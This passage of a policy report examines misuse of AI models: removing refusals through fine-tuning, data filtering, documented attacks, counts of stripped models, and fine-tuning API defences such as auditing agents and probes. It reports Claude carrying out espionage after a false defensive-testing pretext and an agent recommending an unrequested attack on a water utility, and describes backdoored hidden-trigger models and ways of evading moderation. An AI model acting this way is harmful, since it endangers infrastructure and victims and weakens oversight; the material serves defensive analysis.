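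If compliance is already at least 64%, removing the remaining refusals can multiply the number of attempted attacks by at most 1.6. Moving from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 mattered far more on the second of Anthropic's tests, raising the success rate from zero to 4%. For this model and this kind of task, ability limits misuse more than refusals do.

Test results also don't measure actual harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI provider. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find and repair flaws.

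### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to limit what a model is able to do by filtering dangerous material out of its pre-training text. If someone then removes the model's refusals, it should be less able to help with dangerous tasks than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and UK AISI. They filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's pre-training data in several stages. In a later review of the field, Casper and colleagues count this among the experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and they describe the resulting safeguard as more durable than most. The review isn't an independent assessment, because it shares several authors with the experiment.

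The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For a training run the size of gpt-oss-120b's, 1% would be 21,000 chip-hours, or roughly $53,000 to $63,000 at early-2026 prices. The larger drawback may be lost knowledge, because the filter also threw out many harmless documents.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused a filter from an earlier model to remove hazardous biological material, and cut several collections of biology text by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount of biology text. They trained both to stop refusing. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

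Halving a collection is a weak form of filtering. Textbooks, articles and websites repeat the same facts, so half of them will still contain most of those facts several times. The comparison with o4-mini is also indirect, because the two models may have differed in other ways. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the filter, which is expensive for a large model. Casper and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it, but developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check.

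Even a filter that works may remove only part of a new model's improvement over the previous one. Suppose an old model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its successor scores 90% without a filter and 80% with one.

The successor then gains 50 points instead of 60, so the filter removes a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks bigger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model can't do doubles from 10% to 20%. But an attacker who moves from the old model to the filtered one still gets a far more capable tool.

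### Why filtering suits some fields better than others

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. Its effects are less durable for simple tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. One likely reason is that a model can learn a tendency from very few examples, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. To restore a field of knowledge, someone has to collect a lot of material and train the model on it.

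Filtering training data has also worked poorly for niche scientific topics. A model that knows the surrounding field may be able to work out much of what the filter removed. Researchers have found that models can infer facts that no single training document states, so a filter that checks documents one at a time could miss documents that are dangerous only in combination.

Filtering training data is better suited to biology than to hacking because many important facts in biology come from experiments. A model can't easily deduce how a particular organism behaves, and it has no quick way to test a guess. If the filter removes the written record, the model will have trouble filling the gap in its knowledge.

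Hacking is largely a skill, and a model can improve at it through practice because a program can score each attempt. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building exploits. The developer's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training, so a difference in pre-training data can't explain the improvement.

The model card describes the improvement as a surprise, calling it "emergent cyber capability". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A developer who wants to limit the skill can leave out hacking exercises, but if ordinary programming practice produces much of the same ability, limiting it would also make the model worse at programming. Neither account gives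 enough detail to tell how much each kind of training contributed.

Attackers and defenders also need mostly the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and security teams routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering. A developer that filters out everything useful to an attacker will probably make its model worse at writing secure software, a skill many customers want.

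Even in biology, a filter only limits what the model itself knows. An agent with a web browser can look up missing material if it is online, and a user can paste documents into the prompt. The filter then mainly withholds knowledge that is hard to find or that the user wouldn't know to look for. The gpt-oss study gave its biology model a browser partly for this reason, and attributed part of the gain to the browser.

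A person could also train gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Wallace and colleagues were unsure whether this would help an attacker. They thought it might not bring quick gains, since the filtering had made no visible difference to the model, but they also listed it as one way their study could have underestimated the model's worst case.

It is unclear how well filtering will work on larger models. Casper and colleagues point out that models which learn more from each document may need stricter filters. Text in many languages makes screening harder, and a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. The developer may then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

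### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond other available means. To measure it for laboratory work, researchers have to watch people attempt the work with and without the model. Written biology tests can't measure it, because a person given good instructions may still misread them, contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong.

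Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Random assignment should make the people who get AI help similar in other ways to those who don't, so a large difference in results would probably be due to the AI. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

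The trial is better evidence about novices than any written test. It used models of the same generation as o3 and gpt-oss, and the altered gpt-oss had beaten experts on long written questions about biological threats. Such high scores evidently didn't mean that a model of the time could guide a beginner through practical work. The result also fits the tests in which gpt-oss was worse than experts at working out why a procedure had failed. Gpt-oss handles only text, so it can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment.

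The models could have helped some participants even though the trial found no significant difference, because a trial with 153 people in two groups of about equal size can reliably detect only large effects. If 10% of the unaided group succeeded, for example, about 27% of the aided group would have to succeed for such a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

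The trial also can't show how much a model would help people with laboratory training. They would make fewer basic mistakes and might be held up by the kind of specialist question a model answers well, but they would also have less to learn from one. The average result for novices gives little indication of which effect would be larger.

The models Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. Newer models might explain a failed step better or notice a mistake sooner, but rising scores on hacking tests are poor evidence of that, because a model can practise hacking against a program and can't practise laboratory work in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models. They can rerun a test like ExploitBench whenever a new model appears, but a laboratory trial needs participants, supervision and months of work. Evidence about biological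 uplift will therefore tend to describe models that developers have already replaced.

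## Documented misuse of modified models

Outside the laboratory, people have set harmful goals for AI models in three ways. Some instruct a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers. Others download an open-weight model that someone has modified to remove its refusals. Others train a model specifically for the harmful purpose.

Investigators know most about misuse of hosted models, because the provider has records of what customers asked for and what the model did. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a private computer. The best-documented attacks therefore used unmodified models, and the shortage of confirmed cases involving modified ones is only weak evidence that criminals seldom use them.

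### Attacks with hosted agents

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its own model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a team that investigates misuse discovered the campaign. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group aimed Claude at about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

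The group got past Claude's refusals without altering the model, by posing as a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. Real security firms make similar requests, so a model that always refused them would be of little use to defenders. Often, though, the only evidence that the work is defensive is the customer's own claim.

These figures come from Anthropic alone, since only Anthropic could see the records. The share of the work done by Claude also doesn't show which parts people did, and those may have been the hardest. The basic account is still credible because, although it promotes Claude's abilities, it also shows that spies could persuade the company's product to attack governments.

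In early 2026, another attacker broke into several government organisations in Mexico by giving instructions to Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) by ThreatDown, a company that sells security software. One of the organisations was a water utility in Monterrey. The attacker knew nothing about industrial control systems, but Claude, without being asked to look for one, found an interface for controlling the utility's equipment. It classified the interface as critical infrastructure and recommended a targeted attack on it. That attack failed, but the case shows that an agent given a vague goal can find a specific target that the person who set the goal wouldn't have recognised.

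Some hackers write prompts for an AI model into their malware. In June 2025, a Russian state group used a program against Ukrainian government targets that sent prompts to a hosted model and ran whatever commands came back. Because the program doesn't contain the commands, security software has less to recognise. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by the security company Trend Micro, judges this technique unlikely to become common because a provider can cancel the attacker's access and the model's output is unpredictable. ThreatDown reports newer versions that run a model on the victim's own machine, so no provider can cut off access, but the output is still unpredictable.

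Unpredictability can also hurt the attacker. On November 24, 2026, an agent running on GPT-5.4 disguised a password-stealing program as a model and uploaded it to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays an investigation by the security company JFrog, reports that the program ran 14 seconds later on the machine that had made it and published the agent's own access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim.

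Most of the "criminal AI" for sale also depends on ordinary models. ThreatDown sorts these products into disguised mainstream models with a trick for getting past refusals, resold access to legitimate services, and scams that deliver nothing. It calls models that criminals have built from scratch "vanishingly rare". Rapid7 (2026), also a security company, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that stolen access to legitimate services is often the default at the cheap end of the market. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming their readers, so their agreement that hardly any criminal-built models exist is more persuasive than their warnings.

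ThreatDown also relays a case from May 2026, when Google identified what it believed was the first exploit that criminals had developed with AI for a flaw unknown to defenders. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and Google disrupted the campaign before the criminals could use the exploit widely. ThreatDown doesn't identify the model, so the criminals could have used either a hosted model or one stripped of its safeguards.

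### Chatbots in terrorist plots

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists attackers and plotters who consulted AI chatbots in 2025. They include the bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, the person who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, a school attacker in Finland, a man who tried to stab Israeli police officers, and a plotter in Singapore whom the authorities stopped.

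In a wider tally, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 publicly known cases in which an AI tool gave practical help to someone planning or carrying out terrorist, extremist or other mass violence. It links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

Those deaths don't show how much AI contributed, because an attacker may have asked a chatbot about something that was easy to look up, or might have carried out the attack anyway. The totals also don't separate ordinary chatbots from stripped models. But cases like these tend to become public through arrests and trials, so the totals probably lag events by months and miss people who were never caught.

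Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes experts who point out that would-be terrorists can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this in a pilot test of 27 leading models by counting help as usable only if it went beyond what a web search would easily find. It sent the models requests based on real terrorist uses and graded nearly 2,500 responses, about a third of which met that standard.

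The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the material, so a check that looked only at the start of each response would have counted these as refusals. The pilot was an easy test in some respects, because each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the requests covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has listed.

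Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that someone had modified to remove their refusals. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. How much such a model helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker is willing to lie. Across the pilot, compliance was 17% under the original wording and 42% when the same request claimed to be for research. If the modified models respond alike to both wordings, they comply with more than five times as many requests as the pilot average when an attacker is open about wanting to cause harm, but only a little over twice as many when the attacker pretends to be a researcher.

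Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. The low refusal rate matters more for chemical weapons than for knives, because a chemical weapon may require much more technical help.

The pilot graded text but didn't test whether anyone could have carried out the instructions. In the laboratory trial with novices, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a set of biology tasks. Two stripped models are also too few to represent thousands, and some of the answers given to a supposed researcher were appropriate, because real researchers ask such questions too. Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers build its categories into their own tests, which gives it a stake in finding a gap. Even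 so, its results fit the known plots. Someone planning an attack can often get answers from an ordinary chatbot without modifying a model.

### How many stripped models there are

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports that the number of abliterated models rose from zero in 2023 to more than 5,000 by September 2026. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports about 600 on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. ThreatDown searched Hugging Face in July 2026 for a wider set of labels, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and found 6,644 models.

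Academic researchers have looked even more widely. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched for many keywords, including "roleplay". In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the models and datasets each model came from, and used software to infer which ones lacked safeguards.

| Source | Date of count or publication | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | more than 5,000 |
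| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | more than 6,000 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models that their publishers label as lacking safeguards | 6,644 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | October 2025 | Repositories matching a broad set of keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models inferred to lack safeguards | 11,598 |

The highest figures are among the oldest, so the table can't show a trend. The numbers mostly reflect what each group chose to count. Lin and colleagues' total includes models that nobody had stripped of safeguards. The most popular of these, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that never had any. Any of the counts can include the same stripped model several times, because people upload compressed copies for smaller computers.

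ThreatDown's monthly figures are better evidence of growth because they all use the same method. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025, 822 in April 2026 and 611 in June 2026. The 4,322 added over those 12 months make up about two-thirds of all the models ThreatDown found. Michigan Public attributes the growth to new tools that remove refusals automatically. The head of an AI security company told its reporter that removing refusals once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

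The labels seem mostly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the modified models on requests for content such as election disinformation and instructions for committing crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 models from their list and confirmed that none had working safeguards.

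### What the downloads mean

ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days across the 6,644 stripped models it examined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, so the whole collection was downloaded about as often as seven ordinary models of that popularity.

Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can account for many. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that someone who runs a model on a freshly rented computer usually has to download it again each time. In the same study, the top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so a few popular models could make up much of ThreatDown's total.

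Many people who download a stripped model have lawful reasons. Michigan Public's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks, and several social media users said they wanted to generate pornography. Some people object to a few companies deciding which questions a model may answer. Refusals can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, a commercial model's safeguards blocked the company's analysis of the attack records, and ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the company switched to an open-weight model.

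A few publishers advertise harmful uses. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found several stripped models on the site whose descriptions promoted them for offensive hacking. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face removed another in early October but left similar ones up. The label "offensive" doesn't prove criminal intent, because it also covers authorised attacks that security teams carry out on their own systems.

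### Criminal use of stripped models

Lin and colleagues looked for products built on these models. They identified 188 AI applications through seven online directories and found that 52 used models without safeguards. These 52 offered erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted conversation, help with hacking, and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

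Lin and colleagues treat all of this as cybercriminal activity, including erotic stories, which are legal in many countries when they involve only adults. Some of the role-play they found involved children. Readers who assume the "52 malicious applications" are all hacking tools will overestimate the threat to computer systems and may overlook the sexual abuse.

The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to models without safeguards. The main uses were sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. The listings are few compared with the thousands of models available, but each can reach many readers. Experienced members were also teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for paid criminal services. One such service costs $50 a week, according to ThreatDown, so a free model that runs privately is an obvious alternative.

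Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that some criminals use models without safeguards, while others trick legitimate ones. Trend Micro found that criminals still rely mainly on tricking commercial models. One likely reason is that the best hosted models are more capable than anything a person can run on a home computer. The Chinese espionage group also showed that a false story can be enough to get help from one.

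Evidence of misuse by terrorists is weaker. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a supporter of Islamic State who allegedly asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. According to Michigan Public, the supporter made this claim in an online chat room. Michigan Public also reports that a forum member who wanted to use AI for scam calls was referred to a tool that removes a model's refusals. Neither account shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

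NCITE has shown stripped models to members of Congress and their staff. At a demonstration in September 2026, a congressional staffer typed a question about planning a terrorist attack and received a step-by-step plan. The staffer then asked whether to go ahead, and the model answered yes. Samuel Hunter, who helps lead the research, told Michigan Public that he worries most about this kind of encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. This danger is plausible, and tests of technical knowledge would miss it. But a staged demonstration provides no evidence of how often people at risk use such models.

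None of these accounts links a completed cyberattack or terrorist attack to a text model stripped of its safeguards. Such models leave little trace, so some attackers have probably used one without anyone finding out.

### Image models trained for sexual abuse

The clearest evidence of people training models for harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing academic researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

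This probably happened with images first for several reasons. Image models usually have far fewer parameters than language models, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that people much more commonly run and alter them on their own computers. Someone can train an image model with just a set of pictures and judge the results at a glance, without a grader or practice environment. A sexual image of a real person can also harm that person as soon as someone shares it, whereas instructions for a weapon are harmless until someone obtains the materials and follows them.

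Once someone puts an adapted model on a website, other people can use it by typing a request or uploading a photograph. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined the most widely used applications on Hugging Face's Spaces, a service that lets visitors run models in a web browser, and created some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

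These are requests, some of which will have failed. They come from people who had sought out particular image tools, so the percentages can't be applied to everyone who uses AI. But unlike download counts, they show what people tried to do. This is much stronger evidence of harmful intent than exists for stripped text models. It also covers both ways of setting an objective, because visitors only gave instructions and anyone who adapted a model for the purpose trained it.

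### Text models trained for harm

People have trained text models for harmful purposes too. Lin and colleagues distinguish between training on harmful content, which makes a model better at producing it, and training on ordinary data with every refusal removed. The second method makes a model answer anything but doesn't make it especially good at crime. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and Rapid7 lists fine-tuned open-weight models among the products that criminals sell.

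This is consistent with ThreatDown's description of custom criminal models as vanishingly rare, because ThreatDown was describing models built from scratch. Those would cost far more than fine-tuning and would probably be worse than a free model from a large developer.

All the documented cases appear to involve training on examples or editing the weights directly. Researchers have used rewards to train models for harmful behavior in the laboratory, but none of these investigations of real-world misuse includes a confirmed case of a text agent trained for harm by reinforcement learning.

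That number may be too low, because none of the investigators were looking specifically for reward training. An agent trained this way could look like any other capable agent from the outside, and someone who owned the necessary chips could train it in private. But it is also reasonable to expect few cases so far, because reward training takes far more work than typing instructions, and the Chinese espionage group and the attackers in Mexico got as far as they did with instructions alone.

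A criminal who used a paid training service would be easier to discover than one who owned the chips, because the training text would pass through the service's computers.

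## Controls at the fine-tuning API

The provider of a fine-tuning API can turn a customer away, reject the data, restrict the training, test the finished model, monitor its use and shut it down. But most customers are harmless, so the provider has to find the few harmful jobs without blocking many others.

### Before the training starts

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that answers customers' questions in the company's style. It opens an account, uploads 500 sample conversations and starts a fine-tuning job.

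The provider first decides whether to accept the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require Tinker's users to give accurate account details and to confirm that they aren't on a sanctions list or in an embargoed country. A criminal can lie about both, so these rules deter few people unless the company verifies the answers.

The provider can then screen the data. OpenAI does this automatically before a reward-training job runs, and it also screens the customer's test examples. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, described a similar check in 2025. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer gets a list of the categories involved and pays nothing.

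Such screening stops people who upload openly harmful examples, but it misses a lot. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of eight harmful datasets from published research. Yet it flagged 10.75% of the examples in a public collection of helpful answers, including a passage musing about death. In a dataset that mixed examples from this collection with 1% harmful ones, it flagged none of the harmful ones.

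Honest customers also notice when the controls wrongly block their data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, a developer complained that the service had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why.

### Limits on the training

A provider also decides which models customers can train, and how. OpenAI offered reward training on only one model, o4-mini, with at most 50,000 examples. Capping the number of examples offers little protection, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten, the minimum OpenAI accepts for ordinary fine-tuning.

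Restricting the fine-tuning method may not help either. Tinker trains only with LoRA, but Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove nearly all of Llama 2's refusals. The choice of model matters more, because a provider that offers only weaker models limits the capabilities a successful attacker can get.

The provider can also change the training so that a model learns less from harmful text. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this using two reference models, one that refuses harmful requests and one whose refusals have been removed. The two models assign similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the second assigns much higher probabilities to harmful text.

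For each token in a training example, the software compares the safe model's probability, p, with the unsafe model's, q. With the settings An and colleagues recommend, the token keeps roughly this share of its usual influence on the weights:

share = 2p ÷ (p + q), up to a maximum of 1

If both reference models give a token a probability of 0.3, the share is 1 and training proceeds normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.49, the share is 0.04, so the model being trained learns almost nothing from that token. Training on the insurer's conversations should be nearly unaffected. Training on a security company's conversations might be affected if the two reference models assign different probabilities to legitimate text on hacking.

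An and colleagues report that this method preserved refusals under attacks that defeated existing defences, and that models still learned the customer's task. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves. The method also requires the provider to run two more models over all the training data.

### After the training

After fine-tuning finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illegal acts, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Customers can also pause a job to try an unfinished version, but only after that version passes a safety screening. Hacking and biological weapons have no category of their own, although instructions for either could count as advice on illegal acts.

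A standard test can miss a model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances. Several of the harmful models that Egler and colleagues trained looked fairly safe on a test of 330 harmful requests, and the harm appeared only when the researchers adapted the requests to the training data.

Test results can also vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines random differences in the answers of 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, as well as small changes in the training. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

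While a model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can monitor its use, as Anthropic did when it discovered the espionage campaign. It can also withdraw the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but can act faster for safety reasons. Thinking Machines can suspend a Tinker customer immediately, but can't recall an adapter the customer has downloaded.

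### An AI agent as auditor

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that examines a whole fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and can use six tools:

- It can read the training examples one at a time.
- It can get a summary of the entire dataset from another model.
- It can put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compare the answers.
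- It can run the standard test of 330 harmful requests.
- It can run a version of that test adapted to patterns it has found in the training data.
- It can write and run short programs.

The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides what score should raise an alarm.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's own service. The eight harmful models included some trained on disguised harmful content, some that misbehave only after a hidden trigger, and one trained on narrow bad behaviour that spreads to other subjects. The other five were trained on harmless data, such as everyday instructions, facts about proteins and disease, and text in Kashmiri. The agent audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

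With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. It detected every kind of attack at least once. The table shows how much the tools contributed at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could do | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Run the standard test | 19.4% |
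| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and run the standard test | 35.6% |
| Read the data, question the models and run the adapted test | 47.7% |
| Use all tools | 56.2% |

Questioning a model is nearly useless if the agent doesn't know what to ask. The agent can get ideas from the training data and then test them on the finished model.

The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if all 100 had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1% to more than 5%, and the audits covered only five models. The detection rate also depends heavily on the threshold. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the agent with all its tools flagged only 6.2% of the harmful audits.

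Combining audits improved detection. In one version, ten agents audited the same job, and another agent reviewed their reports and investigated further. Using only the training data and the two models, this group flagged 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A basic audit costs about $1, and the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so the ten initial audits would add about 8% to the price of a job.

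A "false" alarm can still point to a real problem. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests it should have refused, though its answers were not very useful. Other alarms were mistakes. For example, the agent gave high risk scores to the model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

All 13 models had learned from examples. In reward training, the harmful aim may be in the customer's grader, so an auditor would have to examine the grader as well.

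### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten of them are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent catches 5.6 of the ten on average and misses 4.4. It also falsely flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 100.

share of alarms that are genuine = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

About 19 of every 20 alarms would therefore be false. The next table applies the same calculation to other rates from the study.

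| Auditor | Harmful jobs caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the data only, 1% false-alarm rate | 2.3 | 100 | 98% |
| All tools, 1% false-alarm rate | 5.6 | 100 | 95% |
| All tools, 5% false-alarm rate | 6.0 | 500 | 99% |

Relaxing the threshold from 1% to 5% would add 400 false alarms and catch, on average, less than half of one additional harmful job. At the same detection rate, half of all alarms would be genuine only if the agent wrongly flagged about one in 1,800 harmless jobs. Egler and colleagues would need far more than five harmless models to measure a rate that low.

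A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would turn away about 100 jobs from honest customers to stop five or six harmful ones. If it sent the flagged jobs to human reviewers instead, they would have to check about 106 jobs rather than 10,000, which seems manageable. But the number of reviews grows with the business. OpenAI, which opened its service in August 2023, later reported that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Every 100,000 jobs would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

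Repeating the audit on flagged jobs would remove some errors, but probably fewer than if the errors were independent, because an agent that misreads protein data once is likely to misread it again.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A provider can also check the model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-Tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, trained probes to detect disguised harmful training data. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even on types of disguise they hadn't been trained on. One likely reason is that a model has to work out what disguised text means before it can use it, so its internal activity reflects that meaning.

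An accuracy figure combines missed attacks and false alarms. If ten in every 10,000 jobs were harmful, and the probes caught 99% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, they would catch nearly all ten but also raise about 100 false alarms. About one alarm in 11 would then be genuine. The probes' real false-alarm rate could be much lower than 1%.

The probes also deal with only one kind of attack. They would be most useful alongside other checks, and Egler and colleagues suggest giving their auditing agent access to this sort of tool.

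### Looking beyond single examples

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, shows that checking training examples or a model's outputs one at a time is an inherently limited defence. Providers therefore also need to examine whole datasets, accounts and finished models.

Examining a whole dataset can show whether it fits the customer's purpose. Five conversations about chemistry might each look innocent but seem out of place among an insurer's 495 conversations about claims and premiums. In Egler and colleagues' tests, summarising the full dataset let the agent catch an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful.

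Checks on accounts matter because an attacker can try again. If each harmful job has a 56.2% chance of raising an alarm and the chances are independent, an attacker who submits three jobs has an 82% chance of getting at least one through, so a provider that only blocks flagged jobs will probably miss one. But there is also a 92% chance that at least one job raises an alarm. If the provider then suspends the account and reviews its other jobs, it will probably stop the attacker, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

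Closing an account after a single alarm would penalize honest customers who run many jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per job, an honest company that runs 50 jobs has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A person should therefore review the account before the provider closes it.

Such a review needs records, which customers may not want the provider to keep. Thinking Machines Lab promises to keep Tinker customers' data confidential and to retain it only as long as necessary to provide the service and comply with the law. That policy protects the insurer's conversations, but it could leave an investigator with little to examine months later.

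Tests of the finished model work better when they account for its training data. In the auditing study, replacing the standard test with an adapted one raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7%. A provider that hosts the model can also compare its later use with the purpose the customer gave. If the insurer's model starts receiving requests to write malware, the provider has reason to investigate, even if the model passed every earlier check.

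### OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off existing customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

Reward training appears to have ended. It worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with customers' fine-tuned versions.

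OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and that prompting was now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI didn't mention safety in the quoted explanation, which fits the evidence that instructing a capable model is easier than training one for most purposes.

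The closure will still remove one way to weaken the refusals of OpenAI's hosted models. It does nothing about open-weight models.

### What other providers allow

Google has moved fine-tuning of its Gemini models to its cloud business. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, its simpler service for developers has had no model available for fine-tuning since May 2025. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes training on examples, followed by an evaluation if the customer asks for one. This evaluation can help a careful customer, but a malicious one can skip it. Google also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 for customers, either with LoRA or by adjusting every weight, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

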